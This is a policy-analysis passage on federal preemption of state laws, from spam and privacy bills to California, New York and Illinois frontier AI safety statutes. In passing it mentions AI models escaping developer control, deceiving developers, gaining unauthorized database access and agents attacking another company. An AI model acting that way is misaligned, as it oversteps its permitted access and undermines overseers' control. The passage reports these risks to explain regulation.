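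Congress acted much faster on email. In September 2003 California banned unsolicited commercial email to or from the state unless the recipient had agreed to it or already did business with the sender. Recipients could have sued for $1,000 per message. The ban was due to start on January 1, 2004, but President Bush signed the federal CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003, and it overrode the ban when it took effect on January 1.

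The federal act lets companies send commercial email until the recipient opts out, and it gives recipients no right to sue. It overrides state laws on commercial email except those against false or deceptive messages. More than 30 states already had anti-spam laws. Congress reasoned that a business could not easily tell which ones applied, because an email address does not show where its owner lives. Websites that use IP addresses to decide which visitors get privacy rights have much the same difficulty.

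Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food had been in force for four weeks when President Obama signed its federal replacement on July 29, 2016. The federal standard lets companies disclose these ingredients through a code that shoppers scan with a phone, and it became mandatory only in 2022. No other state had such a law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states passed similar ones. About half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the food industry worried more about labelling laws spreading to other states, and about what Vermont's law required, than about Vermont alone.

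### What made a federal law possible

Fu and Phillips-Robins draw several conditions for preemption from a century of cases. The industry has to form a national market in which companies gain more from uniform rules than people gain from local ones. State laws must have begun to multiply or conflict, but not yet be so entrenched that states will fight to keep them. Congress has to offer a federal rule to replace the state laws. Supporters of regulation also need to make a deal with an industry that fears additional state laws more than a single federal rule. Major preemption statutes have therefore usually had support from both parties.

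Nutrition labelling is an example of such a deal. In the late 1980s many states were considering labelling bills, and food manufacturers lobbied Congress to override them. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress responded by writing tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The first Bush administration, which had been sceptical of preemption, then supported the bill.

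Congress acted in most of these examples, so they cannot show that it acts whenever the conditions hold. CAN-SPAM also suggests that the number of state laws is a poor measure of how entrenched they are. Some state anti-spam laws were several years old, yet the Senate passed its bill 97 to 0. Few people had benefited from those laws, and no state agency depended on them.

### Net neutrality: agreement on conduct, not on power

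Most members of both parties said they opposed blocking and throttling websites. They disagreed about Title II, the utility-style category the FCC had used for its 2015 rules. Democrats wanted it because it gave the agency power to deal with new kinds of discrimination, while Republicans and internet providers feared the same power would lead to price regulation.

In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the FCC's repeal, under a procedure that lets Congress reverse a recent agency rule by simple majority. Three Republicans joined the Democrats. Supporters in the Republican-controlled House could not collect the 218 signatures needed to force a vote. Democrats then won the House and in April 2019 passed the Save the Internet Act by 232 votes to 190, with one Republican in favour. The bill would have restored the 2015 rules, including Title II, by statute. Senate Republican leader Mitch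 McConnell called it dead on arrival and never brought it to a vote.

Republicans also proposed net neutrality bills. Representative Marsha Blackburn introduced one in December 2017 that would have banned blocking and throttling, allowed paid prioritization, and barred states from adding rules. In February 2019 House Republicans introduced three more that avoided Title II, including one that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers modelled on Washington State's net neutrality law. None of these bills came to a vote, and neither did a Title II bill that Democrats introduced in 2022.

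Internet service is a national market in that traffic crosses state lines, but state net neutrality laws created little pressure for preemption. Few states had passed one, and those laws hardly conflicted because they all drew on the FCC's 2015 rules. AT&T asked Congress for a federal law in 2021, but California's law had cost it too little to make preemption worth accepting Title II.

Each party also had an easier way to get what it wanted through the FCC, which adopted the 2015 rules, their repeal and the 2024 rules by party-line votes of three to two. A party that could not pass its bill could hope to get its whole policy by winning the next presidential election, so it had less reason to accept a compromise statute. The Sixth Circuit's 2025 ruling largely closed this route to Democrats, who should now want a statute more. But providers have less reason to bargain than they did in 2018,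 because they no longer have much to fear from federal utility rules, and the terms of federal broadband grants may free many of them from state rules as well.

### The privacy bill that nearly passed

Privacy came much closer to meeting the conditions. The market for personal data is national, state laws were multiplying, and in 2022 leaders of both parties agreed on a federal replacement, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it that July, 53 to 2, with both no votes from California Democrats.

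The bill would have limited companies to collecting and using data that was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide what a person had asked for, or to serve other purposes listed in the bill. This limit is closer to Maryland's later law than to California's. The bill also banned discrimination in the use of personal data, covered nonprofits, and let individuals sue over a range of violations. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* cites three advocacy groups' comparison of 25 features of the federal bill and California's law. The groups judged the federal bill stronger on 14, the two roughly equal on nine, and California's law stronger on two. They wanted a federal law, so they may have been generous to the bill, but most experts outside California reached a similar view.

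California officials opposed the bill anyway, because it would have overridden state laws "covered by" its provisions. The state's privacy agency voted to oppose it and called it "a Trojan horse". Governor Newsom, the attorney general and Mactaggart's campaign group also lobbied Nancy Pelosi, a Californian who was then Speaker of the House. She said the bill had to keep protecting Californians and that states must be free to respond to new technology. She never brought it to the floor, and it died when that Congress ended.

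The bill also lacked the support of Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for privacy. She thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. Pelosi's refusal therefore may not have been decisive, although a large House majority would have put pressure on Cantwell to compromise.

Brookings thought California's complaints were overstated. The bill left many state laws alone, including general consumer protection statutes, and let California's agency enforce the federal law. But it would probably have replaced the "Do Not Sell" link and the duty to honour Global Privacy Control with its own opt-out. Brookings conceded that California's law might adapt better, since the agency could write new rules without waiting for a legislature.

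That concession has mattered. Maryland, Delaware and other states have since restricted the sale of sensitive data, and California has built a tool that lets people ask every registered data broker to delete their information with one request. A federal ceiling might have blocked some of these measures. But people in states without a privacy law have gone four more years without the rights the federal bill would have given them.

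### From a bipartisan bill to a Republican one

In February 2023 Newsom, California's attorney general and the state's privacy agency asked Congress to pass the ADPPA without its preemption clause (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Attorney General Bonta, Governor Newsom and CPPA File Letter Opposing Federal Privacy*, 2023). Without that clause the bill would have lost its main attraction for business. In April 2024 Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the House committee, announced a new compromise, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), which again combined broad preemption with a right to sue.

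APRA cleared a subcommittee in May 2024 and then lost support on both sides. A coalition of advocacy groups objected to its preemption in *Local, State, and National Advocacy Concerns with APRA's Approach to Preemption* (2024). Civil rights groups turned against it when a June draft dropped its protections against discrimination. House Republican leaders objected too, partly to the right to sue, and the full committee cancelled its vote on June 27.

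Republicans won control of both chambers and the presidency that November. In February 2025 the committee's new chair, Brett Guthrie, set up an all-Republican privacy working group, which spent more than a year on a bill. Representative John Joyce introduced that bill, the SECURE Data Act, on April 22, 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*).

| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
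|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Leaders of both parties in the House, one in the Senate | Republican House chair and Democratic Senate chair | House Republicans |
| State laws displaced | Those "covered by" its provisions, with many exceptions | Most comprehensive privacy laws | Any that "relate to" its provisions |
| Can individuals sue? | Yes, for actual damages | Yes | No |
| Furthest stage | Full committee, 53–2 | Subcommittee | Subcommittee hearing |

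Changing "covered by" to "relate to" could displace more state laws. When a federal statute displaces state laws "covering" a subject, the Supreme Court has required it to substantially take over that subject. The Court has called "related to" language "deliberately expansive". Officials from 17 states pointed out this difference in a letter opposing the bill, the state attorneys general's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026). They feared the new wording could reach data breach laws and even a New Jersey law that hides judges' home addresses. Congress used similar words in 1978 to keep states out of airline regulation.

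The bill follows the laws of Virginia and Kentucky, Guthrie's home state. People could see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, and companies would need consent to use sensitive data. But a company could collect whatever was reasonably necessary for purposes it had disclosed. It could take up to 90 days to answer a request, while California allows 15 days for opt-outs, and it would always have 45 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement. Companies would not have to honour opt-out signals, which the Commerce Department would study for three years. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026) adds that companies could charge for, or ignore, requests beyond the first two each year.

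The bill would replace California's strict privacy law with a weaker national one that only officials could enforce, roughly as CAN-SPAM did with the state's email law.

### The trade that failed

On each bill, business groups and most Republicans wanted preemption, while consumer groups and most Democrats wanted a private right of action, the right of individuals to sue. The 2022 and 2024 bills were both attempts to trade one for the other. In Roll Call's *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard* (2026), Ruth Whittaker of the think tank Third Way said that disagreement over lawsuits helped doom those bills and that Republicans now treat such suits as a red line.

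Companies fear private lawsuits more than regulators because the sums are larger and no official decides whether to sue. At California's minimum of $100 per victim, a data breach affecting a million people could cost a company $100 million, far more than the $2.75 million that Disney paid over ignored opt-out signals. The 2022 negotiators tried to reduce this fear by letting people recover only their actual losses, which are usually small and hard to prove in privacy cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* supports enforcement by officials but "strongly opposes" private suits.

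The trade would also have taken more from Californians than from most other Americans. A federal right to sue would have helped people everywhere, but most people outside California had no state privacy law to lose in 2022. Californians had a privacy law and a privacy agency, and had recently voted for both. Their representatives could reasonably conclude that their constituents would lose more than they gained, even if the country as a whole benefited.

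Disagreement over letting individuals sue seems likely to cause more trouble this time, although National Law Review's *Here We Go Again* (2026) suggests it may cause less because the state laws have avoided such lawsuits. Almost no state lets individuals sue, so companies don't face that risk now and have no reason to accept it in exchange for a federal law. Democrats would then get nothing they value in return for preemption. The Republican bill offers them no such concession, and no Democrat had co-sponsored it by mid-May.

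The bill had a subcommittee hearing on June 3. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, had negotiated the 2022 compromise, which included preemption, but he called the new bill's preemption "sweeping" and complained that it would let companies sell Marylanders' sensitive data, as Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports. Two Republicans also had doubts about how consent would work. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted "a blatant opt-in" before companies share people's data.

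Even if the House passed the bill, it would need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans have only a slim majority (Bloomberg Government, *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*, 2026). In late September, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quoted the privacy analyst Cobun Zweifel-Keegan calling the chance of passage this year "vanishingly small". He named AI's catastrophic risks among the issues competing for Congress's time. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

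### Does delay entrench state laws?

ITIF warns that the longer Congress waits, the harder the patchwork of state laws will be to replace. If so, each new law should gain defenders among officials and members of Congress. It should also make companies want a federal replacement more, so the outcome depends on which effect grows faster.

The officials' side is easier to measure because state attorneys general and their allies wrote to Congress about each of the three bills, asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. StateScoop's *California AG leads call for federal data privacy 'floor, not ceiling'* lists the signatories of the first letter, and Regulatory Oversight's *State AG Coalition Opposes Current Federal Privacy Legislation* (2024) lists those of the second.

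| | July 2022 | May 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with a comprehensive privacy law | 5 | 16 | 22 |
| Jurisdictions whose officials signed | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| Signing jurisdictions with such a law at home | 2 | 4 | 10, counting Vermont's 2026 law |

The number of signatories defending their own state's law grew fivefold, which supports ITIF's claim. But more than half the states with a law still did not sign in 2026. Most of those states have Republican attorneys general, and nearly all the attorneys general who signed are Democrats. Colorado, which has a Democratic attorney general and a fairly strong law, signed none of the letters.

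Virginia's example suggests that an attorney general's party matters more than whether the state has its own privacy law. Virginia has had one since 2021, but its Republican attorney general signed neither the 2022 nor the 2024 letter. His Democratic successor, Jay Jones, signed in 2026, although Virginia's law had changed little and the federal bill he opposed borrowed from it.

Republicans in Congress show the same pattern. Guthrie wants to replace his state's privacy law with a similar national one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, helped write a bill that would override the strictest parts of his own state's law. A member of Congress from a state with a Virginia-style law has little to defend, because the federal bill would keep most of it.

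California has been different because its privacy law created an agency whose job is to defend it. The agency has staff, enforcement powers and a mandate from the 9.3 million Californians who voted for Proposition 24. It has lobbied against all or part of every major federal privacy bill since it began work. In 2022 its lobbying persuaded California Democrats to oppose a bill that their own party's committee chair had negotiated. Only five states had privacy laws that year, but those laws mattered because their defenders included the Speaker of the House.

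Business pressure for a federal law has also grown, but it is harder to measure. Joyce recalled a colleague's account of companies pleading with state legislators, "Please, not one more." The Chamber, TechNet and associations of retailers and online businesses have all asked repeatedly for a national standard. But they support a bill that concedes less in exchange for preemption than they offered in 2022, which suggests that their fear of a patchwork of state laws has not outgrown their other fears. ITIF's proposed standard concedes even less and would take existing rights away from people in most states that have a privacy law.

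Delay has probably made a bargain harder, mostly because the parties' positions have changed rather than because there are more state laws. Preemption divided Democrats in 2022, but by 2026 they were united against it, and Republicans had stopped offering the right to sue that had once persuaded many Democrats to accept it.

Congress has made more progress on children's online safety. In June 2026, the same month as the SECURE Data Act hearing, members of both parties on Guthrie's committee agreed on changes to a children's internet safety bill that included privacy and data broker provisions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reports that the changes addressed Democrats' concerns about privacy and state laws. A bill about one group of users takes less authority from states, which fits Fu and Phillips-Robins's finding that Congress rarely preempts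 a whole policy area at once.

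## What do the state frontier AI laws require, and how alike are they?

While Congress argued over privacy, California, New York and Illinois each passed a safety law for the most powerful AI models. The three laws share most of their wording, and the two later ones are stricter than the first. All three derive from a California bill that the governor vetoed.

### From safety mandates to disclosure

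In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training a model, developers would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. They would have had to hire outside auditors, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model killed people or destroyed property, the state could have fined its developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

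Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He thought California acting alone "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

Newsom then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to propose something better. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), started from the fact that developers know far more about their models' risks than anyone else. It compared AI developers to the tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The report recommended public disclosure, independent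 evaluation, and a system for reporting serious incidents that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

The case for letting developers choose their own safety measures rests on what Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, calls an evidence dilemma. If legislators set detailed rules early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof of harm, they may act too late. A disclosure law leaves the choice of precautions to companies, makes them explain those precautions in public, and gives the government evidence for stricter rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach similarly. Singer and Cuéllar both worked on the expert report, so *Trust but Verify* is partly a defence of their own idea, though it also argues that California will need to strengthen the law.

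Lobbying shaped the law too. An earlier version of SB 53, the legislature's response to the expert report, required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an Assembly committee analysis. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the audits to meet opponents' concerns. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), quotes the experts' warning that "transparency alone is insufficient".

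When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he faulted it for looking only at the largest models. He signed SB 53 in September 2025 even though it also looks only at the largest models, using the same computing threshold, and puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The two bills differ in how much they demand of the developers they cover.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints its text, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, together with its affiliates.

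The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

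Large developers must publish a frontier framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only in-house. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer must explain any material change to its framework within 30 days.

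A developer can break the law by failing to follow its own framework. If a company promises to test whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons and then skips a test, the state can fine it, but a company that never made the promise breaks no rule by not testing. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to write vague frameworks. The ban on materially misleading statements about risk only partly prevents this, since a vague statement is not necessarily misleading.

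When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

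All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model breaking into another company's database probably doesn't count if it hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* notes that models have already gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

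Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks can report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general or federal authorities, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the burden of proof shifts to the company.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek fines, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, so the risk to its reputation probably matters more than the fine. A startup that trains a frontier model also has duties under SB 53, but the law sets no civil penalty for ignoring most of them.

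SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule then violates California law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version went further than SB 53 because it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the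 amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amendments replaced much of the text with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds, the same ten framework topics and the same definition of catastrophic risk. However, New York kept or added several duties:

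- Developers have 72 hours, not 15 days, to report an incident, and the clock starts once they have good reason to believe that one has happened.
- Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name their major owners, and share the cost of running the office.
- The office can write rules and may require additional reports.
- A repeat violation can cost $3 million.

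New York also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Regulators could use the words "in detail" to challenge a vague framework. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

### Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it doesn't require large developers to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028. The delay matters mainly for the audits, because California already requires a framework and New York soon will, but neither requires audits.

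Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the disclosure rules and its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider with access to the unredacted material.

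The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) stresses that the audits test companies against their own standards. An auditor can find that a developer broke a promise, but the law provides no external standard for judging whether the promise was adequate. This audit requirement is much weaker than the one in SB 1047, which would have had auditors check compliance with duties the state had set. Still, it closes a gap in California's law, which gives officials no routine way to find out whether a company follows its framework.

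### Where the laws differ

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common elements of the three laws. The laws differ mostly in how each state supervises developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
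| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Framework | Ten topics | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees | None | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
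| Top fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Accepts equivalent federal rules | For incident reports | For incident reports, with copies to the state | For the whole act, if the federal rules also require audits |

None of these differences forces a developer to break one state's law to obey another's. A developer can satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest requirement on each point. If it learns of an incident on Monday morning and sends the same report to all three by Thursday morning, it has met every 72-hour deadline and is well ahead of California's. The framework it publishes for New York should satisfy California and Illinois. The extra burden is one audit, two registrations and some duplicate paperwork, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

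Conflicts could develop later. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. If California's legislature adopts a new threshold and the other states keep the old one, a company could be a frontier developer in one state but not in another. New York's office could also require reports that other states don't. Even then, developers would mostly face extra duties, not contradictory ones.

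Law firms have reached similar conclusions. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a de facto national compliance standard, because developers operate the same models in every state. The wording of the laws cannot show whether developers actually follow these rules everywhere. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring and says that Illinois adds to an "emerging patchwork", though that phrase describes state AI laws in general better than it describes these three.

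The later states almost certainly copied from the earlier ones. New York's amended act repeats, almost word for word, California's finding that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily. Illinois took its registration rules from New York, including a drafting error. Both acts penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but define only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". This is much stronger evidence of copying between states than the resemblance among state net neutrality laws, which all drew on the FCC's 2015 rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* goes further and calls the three laws an apparently "intentionally coordinated set". The shared text doesn't prove that, since Illinois's drafters could have copied the published laws without speaking to officials in New York or California.

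### Why states did not copy Colorado

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, more than a year before SB 53. As the law firm Alston & Bird explains, it regulates high-risk systems and focuses on algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI decisions that treat people worse because of traits such as race or age. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Both their developers and the organisations using them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

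Other states considered similar laws, but most rejected or narrowed them. Virginia's legislature passed a bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Texas began with a broad proposal and enacted a much narrower law that year. In March 2026 a Hawaii bill on algorithmic discrimination was still pending, according to the Free State Foundation (2026). Colorado rewrote its act in 2026, and a lawsuit challenged it.

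The number of companies affected is part of the explanation. Colorado's law reached banks, hospitals, employers and landlords, which have lobbyists in every state capital. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The high price of regulating AI* argued that national firms would have to redesign their models for Colorado or reduce what they offered everywhere. That probably overstates the problem, since a bank knows where its loan applicants live and could give the extra notices and appeals only to Coloradans. Still, many businesses had a reason to object. The frontier laws, by contrast, apply to a handful of developers, and at least one of them, Anthropic, supported SB 53.

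But SB 1047 also covered only a few developers, and it failed. A better explanation is that SB 53 required little that the leading developers were not already doing, according to the bill's findings. Colorado's law, like SB 1047, required companies to prevent a harm, so companies and regulators could disagree about whether a company had taken enough care. Under SB 53, the main disputes are about whether a company published a document and did what the document says. California's data breach law, which imposed a single clear duty, had spread in much the same way.

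The SB 1047 fight led legislators to rely less on liability and more on transparency, a shift the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw in the main state bills on frontier AI by July 2025. The evidence is thin, though, because only two states have copied one law and none has copied the other. If California's governor had signed SB 1047 in 2024, other states might have had a stricter model to copy.

### A template that gets stricter

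In privacy, most states copied Virginia's milder law rather than California's. In frontier AI, the milder template came from California itself, after the veto and the deletions from SB 53, and New York weakened its own bill to match. No state has yet enacted a weaker version than California's. New York added a shorter deadline and a supervising office, and Illinois added the audits that California had dropped.

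Frontier AI developers may have less to gain from weaker state laws than companies that sell data did. Weaker privacy laws protected revenue from data sales, but a frontier developer that already publishes a framework saves almost nothing if a fourth state requires a shorter one. It gains more if states use identical wording, so it has reason to support exact copies of SB 53 and oppose additions such as audits.

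Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counted more than 1,500 other AI bills introduced in 2026 as of June, though few concern frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists Michigan and Massachusetts bills alongside the three enacted laws as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. A New Jersey bill would go further by requiring companies to run safety tests and report the results to the state. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which opposes these laws, finds that some states are combining frontier rules with child safety measures to get around President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* still named only New York and Illinois as states with frameworks inspired by SB 53.

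## Do AI developers follow the state safety laws everywhere?

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, a year before the New York and Illinois laws take effect, so the evidence so far comes from California. The leading American developers have published frameworks that people in any state can read, but they had all done so before California required it. Incident reporting, which was meant to give officials information the public doesn't have, applies only in California. In its first year, the reporting requirement did not cover an attack by AI agents on another company.

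### Which duties stop at the state line

Some of SB 53's duties are much easier to confine to California than others. The table covers the four main duties described in Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), plus the duty to follow the framework and whistleblower protections.

| Duty under SB 53 | Can a developer confine it to California? | Reason |
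|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | No | Anyone can read the developer's website |
| Follow the framework | Hardly | The developer tests and protects one model for all its users |
| Publish a report on each new model | No | Anyone can read it |
| Send summaries of internal risks | Yes | They go to one state office |
| Report incidents | Yes | Reports go to the same office |
| Protect whistleblowers | Probably | An employer can treat staff in different states differently |

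The precautions in a framework are almost as hard to limit to particular states as the document itself. For example, a company tests a model once for whether it can help with biological weapons, and the result applies to every customer.

AI developers' reports to California under SB 53 are confidential, because the Legislature exempted incident reports and internal risk assessments from public records requests. People outside the state government may therefore never learn of an AI incident that a developer reports. By contrast, when the data broker ChoicePoint told only Californians about its 2004 breach, the rest of the country heard about it from them.

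A limit on training or release would affect every state at once. SB 53 sets no such limit, but developers sometimes set their own. In August 2026, OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI does not train a separate Astra for each state, so it could not have paused the work for California alone.

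California may soon want similar power. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November that would let the state write baseline safety standards, order the emergency shutdown of a model, and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. An order to shut down a model or stop building one would affect customers across the country.

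Rules on how people use chatbots are much easier to confine to one state, because a company can change a chatbot's behaviour for each user. California's companion chatbot law makes operators remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. A company could show the reminder only to users who appear to be in California. It would get some users' locations wrong, as websites do when they limit privacy rights to people in certain states. After Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, the therapy app Ash blocked users there and urged them to write to their legislators.

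### What the developers published

The main American developers have all revised a framework or written a new one since SB 53 passed. Most of the dates and changes in the table come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks.

| Developer | Document | Date | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025, revised three times by July 2026 | A separate document for SB 53 and other laws |
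| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 2025, revised June 2026 | States that it complies with California's act |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Yearly reviews instead of reviews every six months |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 2026 | 57 new commitments, but high-risk models may now be released with safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 2026 | 11 new commitments, 10 stronger ones and 6 weaker ones |
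| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | One document for California and the EU |

OpenAI treats the United States as a single territory but makes some commitments only under European law. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its American company takes responsibility for complying with SB 53 for models "in the United States", not only in California. OpenAI commits to updating a model's safety report when new evidence undermines it, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. It also promises a plan for correcting any breach of the framework, but only under the EU's code of practice.

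Zhu also compared successive versions to see whether developers' promises were getting stronger or weaker. Six revisions came before SB 53 took effect and six after. In the earlier revisions, 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In the later ones, 72 percent did, and Anthropic's voluntary policy accounted for nearly half of those. Developers added 52 commitments in the earlier revisions and 121 in the later ones, but almost half of the 121 were Meta's. Language models did much of the classification and no other person checked it independently, so small differences mean little.

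Developers have not become more open about these changes, although SB 53 requires them to justify material ones within 30 days. Companies' own accounts failed to clearly identify 60 percent of the changes before the law took effect and 67 percent afterwards. Zhu does not blame the law, and the sample is too small to show that anything got worse. But a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing which promises it changed, so the duty may have been too weak to help. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety, has also warned that many developers are quietly retreating from their commitments, according to KQED.

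Microsoft's revision suggests that a legal minimum can even lower a company's standards. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but now promises to do so at least every twelve. It wrote in its list of changes that it adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU code provides for a yearly assessment.

### Legal promises and voluntary ones

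The law firm ZwillGen expected SB 53 to make large developers combine their policies into one framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document for the law but kept their older policies too. Anthropic released its document first, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

SB 53 binds a developer only to its frontier framework, so the state probably can't enforce promises that appear only in a separate voluntary policy, unless the company makes a misleading statement about them. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, and the state would now find those promises the hardest to enforce.

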